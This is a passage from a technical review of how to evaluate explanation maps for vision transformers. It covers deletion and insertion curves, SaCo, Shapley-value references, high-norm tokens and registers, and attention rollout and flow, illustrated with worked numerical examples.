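A random map orders the patches by chance, so it contains no information about the model. On ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, Covert and colleagues measured an area of 0.951 for random order on both insertion and deletion. That is close to the best possible score for insertion and the worst for deletion, but both scores describe the same curve, on which the probability stays high until very few patches remain.

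A random map can score well on insertion because its patches are scattered. A tenth of the image chosen at random usually includes parts of the object, parts of its outline and some of the background. Neighbouring patches tend to look alike, so a scattered sample loses less information than its size suggests. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports that a scattered random map that kept 10% of the pixels retained 51.6% of the class probability on ViT-S/16. Integrated gradients, a method that sums gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, retained only 40.8% with as many pixels. A map can therefore score worse than a random map on insertion because its top patches repeat one another, even if the model did depend on them.

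High random scores also leave methods little room to beat chance on insertion. In the ImageNette comparison, the random baseline had an area of 0.951 on both insertion, where higher is better, and deletion, where lower is better. The best method scored 0.985 on insertion, just 0.034 better than random, and 0.691 on deletion, 0.260 better. Last-layer attention beat random by 0.011 on insertion (0.962) and by 0.158 on deletion (0.793). Attention rollout did worse than random on insertion (0.938) but better on deletion (0.880).

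*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) also prefers deletion because it starts from the real image and at first stays close to it, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary blank image. The paper notes that insertion tends to favour spread-out maps and deletion sharp ones, which is a reason to report both.

### Scores that use the map's values

Deletion and insertion use only how the map ranks the patches. A map that gives two patches scores of 0.90 and 0.10 gets the same result as one that gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Correlation-based tests also use the values of the scores. The tester removes many random sets of patches, adds up the map's scores for each set, and correlates these sums with the drops in the model's output. A version called sensitivity-n uses sets of one fixed size at a time, and another version mixes sets of all sizes.

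Mixing patch sets of different sizes appears to inflate the correlation. On ImageNette, Covert and colleagues found that eight of eleven methods scored between 0.68 and 0.71. One of them was SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image and did no better than random on deletion. This is probably because, when all of a map's scores are positive, a larger set has a larger sum and usually causes a larger drop, whatever pattern the map shows. The results for incorrect classes fit this explanation. Removing patches of a dog tends to raise the probability of "church", for example, and SmoothGrad and several other methods scored about −0.68 on incorrect classes. Using sets of a fixed size avoids the problem.

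Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) proposed the salience-guided faithfulness coefficient (SaCo) in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*. SaCo also uses the map's values but does not remove pixels cumulatively. The tester sorts the pixels by score and divides them into K equal groups, usually ten. The tester then replaces each group in turn with the image's mean value, records the drop in the predicted class's probability, and restores the group. Finally, the tester compares every pair of groups. If the group with the higher total score caused at least as large a drop as the other, the difference between their total scores counts as positive; otherwise, it counts as negative. SaCo is the sum of these signed differences divided by the sum of their absolute values, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

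Take four groups with total scores of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and drops of 0.40, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05. The six pairs differ by 1.50 in total. Only the second and third groups are in the wrong order, and their scores differ by 0.15, so

```
SaCo = (1.35 − 0.15) / 1.50 = 0.80
```

SaCo's main advantage is that a random map scores about zero. On the older cumulative scores, Wu and colleagues found that a random map did about as well as some established methods and occasionally better. In one photograph of a linnet, removing the top 30% of pixels cut the probability by more than 0.9 for two attention-based maps and for a random one. On ImageNet, with pixels split into ten groups, the ten methods they tested had SaCo scores between 0.01 and 0.46, with last-layer attention at 0.18.

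SaCo has its own arbitrary setting, the number of groups K. Raising K from 5 to 20 lowered the score of last-layer attention from 0.32 to 0.14 and reversed the order of some other methods. SaCo also misses redundancy between groups because it removes only one at a time.

### Randomised weights

Another check, which requires no masking, is to compare the trained model's map with one from a copy of the model with random weights. If the two look alike, the map reflects the image or the architecture rather than anything the model learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced such checks in 2018, and Covert and colleagues cite their work as evidence that some gradient-based methods fail them.

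The outcome of a randomisation test on attention maps depends on which weights the tester randomises. Randomising only the classification head makes the predictions meaningless, but the class token's attention row in the last layer and attention rollout stay unchanged, because both depend only on layers before the head. Randomising the query and key weights instead changes every attention map, so that version is easy to pass. A failure counts heavily against a map, but a pass is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a map can change with the weights and still rank the patches badly.

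### Boxes and outlines measure plausibility

Many papers also compare maps with boxes or outlines that people drew around objects. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit when its highest point lies inside the box. Segmentation scores such as intersection over union (IoU) use a black-and-white mask made from the map. IoU is the area the mask and the object share, divided by the total area they cover.

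These scores can penalise a faithful map. Petsiuk and colleagues note that if a model uses the road to predict "car", a map that correctly highlights the road loses points because the road lies outside the car's box. Samek and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 3, where the empty space on the left helps to distinguish it from an 8, but an outline of the digit leaves that space out.

Changing one setting of a method can also lower plausibility while raising faithfulness. Su and Luo varied the temperature, which controls how evenly their method spreads attention over the patches. Raising it from 2 to 3 lowered IoU from 0.370 to 0.206 but increased the gap between least-first and most-first removal from 0.463 to 0.490. They kept the temperature at 2, which gave the better IoU.

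Checking where a map points tests its faithfulness only if the tester knows what the model uses. Jain and colleagues mention one way to ensure this, by modifying the training data so that a model can reach high accuracy only by relying on a known feature. A hospital could make lettering in the corner of its X-rays that feature, then check whether the map highlights the letters.

### Shapley values as a reference

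Removing patches singly misses redundancy, and a deletion curve follows only one of many possible orders. Shapley values, which come from game theory, take account of every order. The value of patch i is the average change in the output v when i joins a set S of other patches:

```
φᵢ = (1/d) · Σ_S [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ] / C(d−1, |S|)
```

Here d is the number of patches, |S| is the size of the set, and C is the number of sets of that size. Suppose the probability of "dog" is 0.1 with neither of two patches and 0.9 with either or both. Removing either patch alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so one-at-a-time removal gives both a score of zero. The Shapley value of each is (0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.4, and the two values add up to the full rise of 0.8.

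An image with 196 patches has about 10⁵⁹ possible sets of patches, far too many to try. Covert and colleagues therefore trained a second vision transformer, ViT Shapley, to estimate the Shapley values. They first fine-tuned the classifier to handle missing patches, then trained ViT Shapley so that its scores for a random set of patches add up to roughly the change in probability that the set produces. This training needs no true Shapley values, and they proved that its loss bounds the estimation error. The estimates were as accurate as those from about 120,000 runs of the model with KernelSHAP, a standard sampling method.

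ViT Shapley had the best insertion and deletion scores on ImageNette. On MURA, a set of bone X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, its deletion area was 0.307, compared with 0.847 for random order. For the nine incorrect classes on ImageNette, its insertion area was 0.093, compared with 0.005 for random order and 0.023 for the next best method.

This success is partly expected, because Shapley values summarise the effects of removing patches, and deletion and insertion measure those effects, here with the same fine-tuned classifier. ViT Shapley is still a useful reference for what attention maps miss, though its values are estimates and describe the fine-tuned copy. Su and Luo put its training time at about 19 hours per dataset and left it out of their 1,000-class comparison because it did not scale that far.

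### Four ways of masking a breast MRI

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much the choice of masking matters. They used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant", and kept 116 for testing. The model, a vision transformer that processes a scan slice by slice and then combines the slices, reached an accuracy of 0.57. They compared seven attribution methods and four kinds of masking, removing patches in steps of 5%.

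The table gives deletion areas for a random map and three of the methods. Grad-CAM weights the model's internal features by their gradients for a chosen class, and HiResCAM is a variant of it. Gradient Attention Rollout adds gradients for a chosen class to attention rollout.

| Map | Black | Image's minimum value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
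| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black masking, the best map beat the random one by 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best maps beat random by 0.176. The gap grew mostly because the random map's score changed. The "black" value was far outside the scans' range, so a black patch probably disrupted the model wherever it was, and the order of removal hardly mattered.

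Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of methods depends on the masking. The evidence is weaker for the top two methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which swap first place by margins of 0.010 or less, with overlapping confidence intervals. With 116 scans and one model, the study gives much better evidence that poor masking hides the difference between a good map and a random one than about which method ranks first.

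It also compares maps that depend on the class with maps that do not. On deletion with attention masking, where lower scores are better, last-layer attention (0.407) and attention rollout (0.413) looked clearly worse than Grad-CAM (0.336). Poolpol and colleagues then removed the class information from the gradient-based methods by averaging each method's maps over the three classes. Gradient Attention Rollout's score rose to 0.409, about the same as last-layer attention, and Grad-CAM's rose to 0.475, which is worse. Much of the gradient-based methods' advantage therefore came from class information. However, averaging is a crude way to remove that information and may have damaged Grad-CAM in other respects.

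### Controls for a sound test

Every comparison should include a random map, tested with the same masking and images as the other maps and averaged over several draws. This is a weak control, though, since any map that finds the object will usually beat a random one on deletion. Jain and colleagues used a stricter control when they scored LIME maps on ViT-S. They included maps made for ResNet-50 and for a second ViT-S that differed only in its random starting weights. The first ViT-S's own maps did best, the second ViT-S's maps came next, and ResNet-50's maps did little better than random. If a map made for another model does just as well, the test has measured something about the image rather than how this model uses it.

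The tester should also repeat the test with at least two kinds of masking, including one that drops tokens or masks attention. If the ranking of two maps reverses between kinds of masking, the test does not show which map is more faithful. If a map beats the random one only under black fill, the black squares themselves may be causing the result.

Finally, the tester should choose the target class before computing any maps. Samek and colleagues tracked the predicted class and Covert and colleagues the true one, and the two differ whenever the model is wrong. The predicted class is the natural target for explaining why the model made a mistake. The tester must give the same class to every method that accepts one and compare the other methods separately. To explain why the model scored one class above another, the tester should record the difference between their two scores, because a probability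 also depends on the scores of all the other classes.

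## Reading attention from a single layer

Displaying the class token's attention row from one layer takes a single run of the model and no gradients, but it requires choosing a layer and a set of heads. The result also depends on how the network was trained, which people who download a trained model can easily overlook.

### How the row changes with depth

In layer 1, the class token's row of the attention map cannot reflect what the picture shows as a whole. The class token starts out the same for every image, so each head computes the same query for it, and a patch's key depends only on that patch's pixels and position. Each head therefore scores each patch separately with a fixed filter. It might give high scores to furry textures near the centre, but it cannot give a patch a high score for being part of a dog-shaped outline.

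Researchers first described the later layers through attention distance, a measure from the original vision transformer paper by Dosovitskiy and colleagues. For patch i it is

```
distance(i) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · (pixels between patch i and patch j)
```

Raghu and colleagues averaged this over 5,000 images for each head. The lowest layers had a mix of local and global heads, and the highest layers had only global ones. When they trained the larger models on ImageNet alone, local heads did not develop in the lowest layers, so the pattern depends on the training data as well as depth.

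However, attention distance is of little use for interpreting a heat map. A head that spreads its weight evenly over a 224-pixel image has an average distance of about 117 pixels, and a head that puts its weight on one distant object can have the same average. The class token also has no position, so the measure is calculated from the patch tokens' rows of the attention matrix, and in the last layer those rows have no effect on the label.

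*Teaching Matters* (2023) examines the class token's row directly, averaging it over 5,000 ImageNet images for six training methods. In layers 7 to 12, the averages for supervised models and CLIP (which learns from images paired with text) show sparse, repeating patterns. DINO and MoCo, which learn from images without labels, produce blobs centred on the object. The averages for MAE and BEiT, which learn to reconstruct hidden patches, vary from head to head. Averaging over so many images blurs anything that moves with the content, so an isolated point that remains probably marks a position that receives weight in many images. A late-layer map from a supervised model may therefore partly show a fixed bias toward certain positions.

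An attention map from a middle layer can look convincing before the class token is at its most useful for classification. *Teaching Matters* reports that all the models it studied separate salient objects from the background by the early-to-middle layers. But in CLIP's ViT-L/14, according to *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025), a linear classifier did worse on the class token than on an ordinary patch token in the middle layers, and the class token overtook the patches only in the final ones. The class token also changes most in the second half of ViT-B/16, so the last layer is a sensible default for a map meant to bear on the label, although by then each patch token contains a lot of information from other patches. A deletion test is another way to choose the layer, but it should be run on separate images, because picking the best of 12 layers on the image being explained favours maps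 that score well by chance.

### Averaging heads, or choosing one

Suppose one of twelve heads puts a weight of 0.60 on patch A and the other eleven put none on it, while all twelve put 0.05 on patch B. Averaged over the heads, both patches get 0.05 and look equally bright in the attention map. They may still affect the class token very differently, because each head multiplies its weights by its own values and output projection.

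Heads also have different functions. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates the position and content of tokens and finds that some heads match content with content, some content with position, and some position with position. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) reports that patterns unrelated to content often occur in lower-layer heads and content-dependent ones in higher-layer heads. One first-layer head in its examples is important because of the class token's attention to itself, which a heat map leaves out.

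Averaging makes attention patterns more even. Rola measured how much the two most dissimilar rows of an attention matrix differ, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In the base-size DINOv2, a successor to DINO, the median across individual images was 0.43–0.94, depending on the layer. Averaging the matrices over 512 images lowered this range to 0.19–0.78. Similarly, a matrix averaged over heads can never score higher than the mean of the individual heads' scores.

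The alternative is to show a single head, and authors naturally choose one that looks good. This changes the claim from "the class token took information from here" to "one of the heads took information from here". The chosen head may also highlight the object by chance. If each head had an independent 5% chance of highlighting the object for no relevant reason, at least one of 12 heads would do so in 46% of images, and at least one of 144 in nearly all of them.

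*Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) replaces hand-picking with a more systematic method. It clusters all of a model's heads by their patterns and combines only the object-centred ones, which are spread through the network. This helps to locate objects, but because it chooses heads for finding objects, the resulting map would highlight the dog even in a classifier that relied on the snow. For an explanation, it is better to set each head's output to zero in turn, record how much the target score changes, and display the heads with the largest effect. This test identifies the heads that influence the score, but it doesn't show that the brightest patches in their maps influence it too.

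### Why DINO's heads outline objects

Some of the most admired single-layer maps come from DINO. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) shows the class token's row of the attention matrix for individual heads in the last layer. Several heads traced objects closely, even though the model was trained without labels or outlines.

DINO trains two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. It cuts two large crops and several small ones from each photograph, and each large crop typically covers more than half of the image. The student processes every crop, while the teacher processes only the large ones. Training adjusts the student so that its output for one crop matches the teacher's output for a different crop of the same photograph, and the teacher's weights move slowly toward the student's. The outputs are lists of numbers with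 no assigned meaning.

A crop of a dog's ear must therefore lead to the same output as a crop of the whole dog on a lawn. In photographs centred on one object, that object is the thing the crops most reliably share, so a class token that collects information from all of it will match well. This explanation for the outlines is an inference, but the comparison in *Teaching Matters* fits it. MoCo also matches different views of a photograph and produces object-centred blobs, while MAE and BEiT, which reconstruct hidden patches, don't produce them. Matching crops can't be sufficient by itself, because DINOv2 does it too and its maps are much messier.

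Supervised training does less to encourage attention to the whole object. If snow and a pair of ears are enough to predict "husky", training doesn't reward attending to the rest of the dog. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) cites the resulting gap on PASCAL, a set of photographs with hand-drawn outlines. Masks made by thresholding the attention weights had an intersection over union (IoU) of 45.9% for DINO and 27.3% for a supervised vision transformer.

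That comparison measures only plausibility, meaning agreement with human outlines. It cannot show more because users get labels from DINO by training a linear classifier on its frozen output. For a given image of a dog, a classifier of dog breeds and a classifier of indoor and outdoor scenes would therefore share the same maps outlining the dog, much as networks shared the attention that Li and colleagues copied between them.

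### Bright specks in the background

DINOv2 performs better than DINO on most tasks, but its attention maps were less clean, which surprised its users. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noted that it also did surprisingly badly with LOST, an algorithm that finds objects from a network's features without labels. Its attention maps had a few intensely bright specks, often in empty background. At the model's output, the token vectors for those patches were roughly ten times as long as the others. In the giant DINOv2, most vector lengths (norms) were below 100 and a separate group was far above, so Darcet and colleagues set a cutoff at 150. They found that 2.37% of patch tokens exceeded it, or about six in an image of 256 patches.

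These high-norm tokens emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training. They appeared where a patch looked much like its neighbours, which suggests that the model could discard the patch's own content without losing much information. Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on single tokens from the giant DINOv2 to find out what the tokens held instead.

| What the linear model predicts | Ordinary patch token | High-norm token | Class token |
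|---|---|---|---|
| Patch's position (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% | not tested |
| Patch's pixels (error, lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 | not tested |
| Aircraft model (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| ImageNet class (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

A high-norm token thus holds a lot of information about the whole image but little about its own patch. The difference on ImageNet is small here, but *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and found a much larger one, with 50.0% for ordinary tokens and 68.3% for high-norm ones.

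High-norm tokens also occur in smaller models. Darcet and colleagues found them only in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes, but in their replication, Baxevanakis and colleagues found them in small versions of the supervised DeiT-III and in the base-size OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. They also found that not every bright speck in an attention map is a high-norm token. In DINOv2-L, some patches dominated the map while their norms looked normal, so an auditor who screens only for high norms will miss them.

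### Registers, and moving the specks without retraining

Darcet and colleagues added a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input sequence during training to give the model somewhere else to store global information. They discarded these tokens at the output. One register was enough to remove the visible specks, but they used four, which add less than 2% to the computation. Registers raised DINOv2's success rate at finding objects with LOST on PASCAL VOC 2007 from 35.3% to 55.4%, while OpenCLIP's fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. Classification accuracy hardly changed.

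Registers have to be there from the start of training, which is no help with a model already in use. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, looked for the mechanism instead. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, the long vectors appeared after the MLP of layer 6, and fewer than ten of its neurons were consistently very active at those patches. Jiang and colleagues then:

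1. ranked the neurons in the layers before the long vectors appear by their average activity at high-norm patches, and kept the top ten;
2. appended one extra token, filled with zeros, to the input;
3. copied each chosen neuron's highest activation to that token and set the neuron to zero everywhere else.

The long vectors and the attention moved to the extra token, and OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet stayed the same. But switching the neurons off without moving their activity lowered accuracy by about 20%.

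Jiang and colleagues could also move the specks to arbitrary patches, even in the shape of a heart. In another experiment, they moved the specks onto misleading text written on an object. The text fooled CLIP in 50.5% of cases without the specks and 7.5% with them, almost the same as when the text was painted over (7.6%). So the brightest patches on an attention map can be ones whose own pixels the model has largely discarded.

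Cleaner maps aren't always better, even by plausibility. When Jiang and colleagues turned last-layer attention into masks, the extra token raised mean IoU from 34.7% to 40.0% for OpenCLIP but only from 38.3% to 38.9% for DINOv2. The DINOv2 version trained with registers scored 33.9%, lower than the original.

In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) studied background patches in DINOv2-L that drew more last-layer attention than any object patch. These patches first attended unusually strongly to the class token, with a weight of 0.40 at layer 15. Their norms rose sharply from about layer 17, and the class token's attention to them rose at layers 18 to 20. To test whether the first step causes the others, Ma and colleagues blocked all patches from attending to the class token. The average norm of the affected patches fell from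 523 to 124, and their share of the class token's last-layer attention fell from 29% to 12%.

This result, from 100 images, is good evidence for one cause. There are probably others, since a norm of 124 is still more than twice that of ordinary patches. The result is also compatible with Jiang and colleagues' finding, because the patches may take in global information through attention before particular MLP neurons lengthen their vectors.

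Newer models' features also have problems that long vectors don't explain. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) traces the poor object separation of DINOv2 and DINOv3 to a set of feature directions that dominates the similarities between patches. In the small DINOv2, where Baxevanakis and colleagues saw no high-norm specks, scaling those directions down raised the score on one video segmentation test from 23.7% to 69.6%.

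### When the class token takes little from the patches

An attention map from a model with registers can look clean because it shows only the patches and leaves out important weights on the registers. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested this on DINOv2 by letting the class token take input only from patches, or only from registers, in the last layer. The patch-only output closely matched the normal output in the small and base models, but not in the large and giant models. In the giant model, the register-only output was closer. For one image whose attention map looked tidy, the giant model's patch contribution had a cosine similarity of −0.009 with the full attention output, so the two vectors were unrelated.

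The same thing can happen without registers. In the original giant DINOv2, the class token's vector is nearly complete before the last layer, and the residual connection carries it through. The last layer's attention makes only small corrections, so a heat map of it reflects those corrections but can be misread as explaining the whole decision.

Lappe and Giese's experiment is a good routine check before publishing a last-layer map. The check is to run that layer once with the class token's attention to patches set to zero. If the prediction stays the same, it didn't need the step that the map describes. It also helps to report how much of the class token's attention goes to patches.

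Some authors colour each patch by the similarity between its final token and the class token instead of using attention weights. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) shows that the resulting map can be badly misleading. In a supervised ViT-B/16, the most similar patch lay inside the object's box in only 42.7% of images, and adding registers left the figure at 41.5%. Masking patches in the input showed that the map ranked their importance nearly backwards. Removing the most similar half did not reduce accuracy, while removing the least similar 70% reduced it by up to 60%.

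Shi and colleagues conclude that the model uses background patches as shortcuts for representing the whole image. This fits the results if "patches" means the tokens, into which information about the object has spread, because the background pixels themselves were evidently dispensable. Similarity between tokens cannot stand in for attention either, because queries and keys are computed from normalised vectors, and *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) finds that this normalisation brings the similarity between class and patch tokens close to zero.

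### Models without a class token

Many vision transformers average their final patch tokens and classify the result, so there is no class token's row to display. Baxevanakis and colleagues handled two such models, Swin and PVT, by averaging the attention matrix over all its rows as well as over heads. A patch's brightness is then the average weight it receives. Simple algebra supports this. With N patches, the average of what one head's attention step produces is

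```
(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ = Σⱼ āⱼ vⱼ    where āⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ
```

so āⱼ plays the part that the class token's weight on patch j plays elsewhere. The match is only exact up to this point, because the MLP then transforms each token separately before the model averages them.

The column average has a further flaw in Swin, which computes attention only within small windows of the image. Each row of attention weights sums to 1, so a window of 64 patches always has a total weight of 64. A window of empty sky is as bright on average as one containing the dog's face, and only differences within a window are informative. PVT shrinks the grid of keys and values before attention, so each column covers more than one patch.

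A pooled model does allow another single-layer map. If the classifier is linear and acts directly on the average, the score for a class is the average of the scores it would give each final token, plus a constant. Colouring each patch by its token's score therefore shows exactly how much each token contributes to the class score, and the map differs between classes. However, the tokens also contain information from elsewhere in the image, so the map doesn't show how much each patch contributes by itself.

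The rules about specks also don't fully carry over to Swin and PVT. High-norm tokens in Swin clustered on coherent parts of the image instead of scattering, and those in PVT were worse than ordinary tokens for predicting the class (63.5% against 69.3%).

### Recognising the faults in a picture

| What the map looks like | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A few bright specks in the background | Tokens that store global information | Plot token norms; compare dropping the tokens with covering their pixels |
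| Dark everywhere except one or two points | A colour scale stretched by those points | Cap the scale at, say, the 95th percentile |
| Almost uniform | Averaging over heads, or a head with no preference | Plot the heads separately; state the total weight on patches |
| Much the same for every image | Heads that respond to position | Compare with the average map over many images |
| The same for every class | Normal for raw attention | Use a method that takes the class as an input |

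The comparison in the first row is the most informative. If dropping a speck's token changes the prediction but covering its pixels does not, the model was using the token for storage. But covering the pixels may cause the model to store the information at another patch, so it's worth plotting the norms again afterwards.

An attention map can look sensible and still be fragile. In *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) show that slight changes to an image can move attention to the wrong region, and they treat stability as part of faithfulness. That requirement seems too strong when the prediction also changes, since a faithful map should then change too. If the class scores stay the same while the highlighted region moves from the dog to the fence, the map deserves much less trust.

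## Multiplying attention across layers with rollout

A map drawn from the last layer shows which tokens the class token drew information from, but not which input patches that information originally came from. Attention rollout tries to trace it back to the input by multiplying the attention matrices of all the layers. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced rollout as a visualisation and debugging tool for text models. It needs only the attention matrices from a single run, with no gradients and no choice of layer, which probably explains much of its popularity.

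### From the residual connection to a product

The derivation starts from a heavily simplified layer. Average the heads to get one attention matrix A, and suppose that every token passes on its own vector unchanged, so that the value and output projections disappear. Leave out normalisation and the MLP as well. All that remains of the layer is

```
Z′ = Z + A Z = (I + A) Z
```

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It stands for the residual connection. Each row of I + A sums to two, so Abnar and Zuidema halve it:

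```
Ã = ½ (I + A)
```

Row i of Ã gives the share of token i's new vector that comes from each old vector. Half comes from token i itself through the residual connection, and the other half comes through attention. Applying the layers one after another multiplies these matrices:

```
R = Ã_L · Ã_(L−1) · … · Ã_1
```

Under the simplifications, row i of R gives the share of token i's final vector that comes from each input token. The heat map is the class token's row with the class token's own entry removed. A program can compute this row without the rest of R by taking the class token's row of the last Ã and multiplying it by each earlier matrix in turn.

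A random walk gives the same numbers and is easier to picture. The walk starts at the class token after the last layer and moves down through the network. At each layer, it has a 50% chance of staying at the current token; otherwise it jumps to a token drawn at random according to the current token's attention weights. A patch's rollout score is the probability that the walk ends there. In a 12-layer model, the walk makes six jumps on average and can reach any given patch by about 10²⁵ different paths.

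### Two layers, three tokens

Suppose a model has two layers, a class token (CLS) and two patches, a and b. The table lists each row in the order (CLS, a, b).

| Row | Layer 1: A | Layer 1: Ã | Layer 2: A | Layer 2: Ã |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.35, 0.05) |
| a | (0, 0.4, 0.6) | (0, 0.7, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) |
| b | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) |

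In a last-layer map, a is seven times as bright as b. Rollout uses the class token's row of layer 2 to weight the three rows of layer 1:

```
0.6 · (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) + 0.35 · (0, 0.7, 0.3) + 0.05 · (0, 0, 1)
   = (0.36, 0.305, 0.335)
```

Now b has a slightly higher score than a. Of b's 0.335, 0.18 reached the class token directly in layer 1 and was carried forward by the residual connection. Another 0.105 came through a, whose token had already mixed in information from b in layer 1 before the class token attended to it in layer 2. This indirect path matches the example of the bird's wing and the patch of sky, and a last-layer map attributes all of this 0.105 to a. Only the remaining 0.05 came from b's own token in layer 2.

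Multiplying out the two factors gives another way to read the result:

```
R = ¼ (I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁)
```

The class token's rows of these four terms are (1, 0, 0), (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.04, 0.32, 0.64), and their average is again (0.36, 0.305, 0.335). So rollout is an unweighted average over every combination of using or bypassing each layer's attention. With 12 layers there are 4,096 terms, one of which is the last-layer attention map.

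The order of the factors matters, and it's easy to get wrong in code. Computing Ã₁Ã₂ instead of Ã₂Ã₁ changes the class token's row to (0.40, 0.32, 0.28), which again ranks patch a above the other patch.

### How Abnar and Zuidema tested it

Abnar and Zuidema chose a text task where it is fairly clear which word should matter. The model reads a sentence up to its verb and predicts whether the verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", a good model should rely on "key" and ignore "cabinets". Their transformer had six layers with eight heads each, classified from a class token, and was 96% accurate.

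The rollout paper estimated each word's importance by replacing the words one at a time with a marker for an unknown word and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changed, a method it called blank-out. It then computed the Spearman rank correlation between these scores and the class token's attention for 2,000 test sentences. The table gives the average correlations; "flow" is a second method from the same paper.

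| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout matches blank-out scores far better than raw attention does. The gap is smaller with input gradients, where rollout gets 0.54, flow 0.61 and raw attention 0.46.

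But raw attention in layer 1 scores 0.69, almost as high as six layers of rollout, and the scores for gradients are equally close (0.53 against 0.54). Rollout's main advantage in this model is therefore that users don't have to know beforehand which layer to choose. This helps because the class token's attention in layers 3 and 4 has no useful relation to either measure. These results don't establish that tracing attention through the layers recovers information that no single layer contains.

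The layer 1 column is also odd. The correlation falls from 0.69 for raw attention to 0.32 for rollout, although the two differ there only by the identity matrix, which halves the weight of every word and leaves their order unchanged. Only the class token's relative position can change, so the correlations presumably include that token, and part of each figure reflects where a method ranks it. Heat maps leave out the class token, so the figures may not apply to them.

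The results were much weaker on DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. On 100 sentences, all three rankings were close to unrelated to the input gradients, with last-layer correlations of 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Each correlation varied between sentences with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so differences of 0.04 or 0.05 are barely distinguishable from noise.

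Abnar and Zuidema also looked at individual sentences. In one that the model classified correctly, rollout gave high scores to both the subject, "article", and the distracting noun "systems". In one that it got wrong, rollout favoured a plural noun that wasn't the subject, and they suggest that this can explain the error. It may, but a distracting noun also scored highly in the sentence the model got right. They tried two further sentences on BERT to see whether it would fill a gap with "his" or "her". Rollout agreed with the model's preference in one, and flow agreed in both.

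### Attention flow

Rollout treats an attention weight as a proportion, so a token that gives token b a weight of 0.3 takes exactly 30% of its information from b. Attention flow treats the weight as a capacity, like the width of a pipe. An input token's score is the largest amount that could flow between it and the class token without exceeding the capacity of any connection.

A path can carry no more than its narrowest connection allows. In the three-token example, the flow to b is min(0.6, 0.3) through the class token, min(0.35, 0.3) through a and min(0.05, 1) through b:

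```
flow to b:  0.30 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.65
flow to a:  0.10 + 0.35 + 0    = 0.45
```

Flow also gives b the highest score, by a wider margin than rollout does. The scores don't sum to one because each is calculated separately, using the full capacity of the network. Adding up the flow along each path works here only because the paths share no connections. In a deeper network, paths do share connections, so a program has to solve a maximum-flow problem for each token.

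Flow therefore takes much more computation than rollout. According to Abnar and Zuidema, rollout takes on the order of d·n² operations for d layers and n tokens, while flow takes d²·n⁴. For ViT-B/16, with 12 layers and 197 tokens, these come to about 470,000 and 220 billion. The difference hardly mattered for the short sentences they used. For images, it is probably the main reason rollout became common and flow did not, even though flow did slightly better on the gradient comparison and reached its best scores in earlier layers.

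Flow also has a theoretical argument in its favor. In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) proved that the flows through tokens of the same layer are Shapley values, and argued that rollout scores cannot be. The payoff in their game is the total flow through the attention graph. But someone asking about a prediction cares about the probability of a class, which is the payoff in the Shapley values that Covert and colleagues estimated for vision transformers.

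The proof also computes the flow once, with all tokens present, so leaving out a token only subtracts that token's share from the total. Each token's Shapley value is therefore the share it was given at the start. Any fixed list of scores, including a row of rollout scores, also consists of Shapley values if the payoff of a set is defined as the sum of its scores. The theorem therefore gives little reason to trust flow over rollout.

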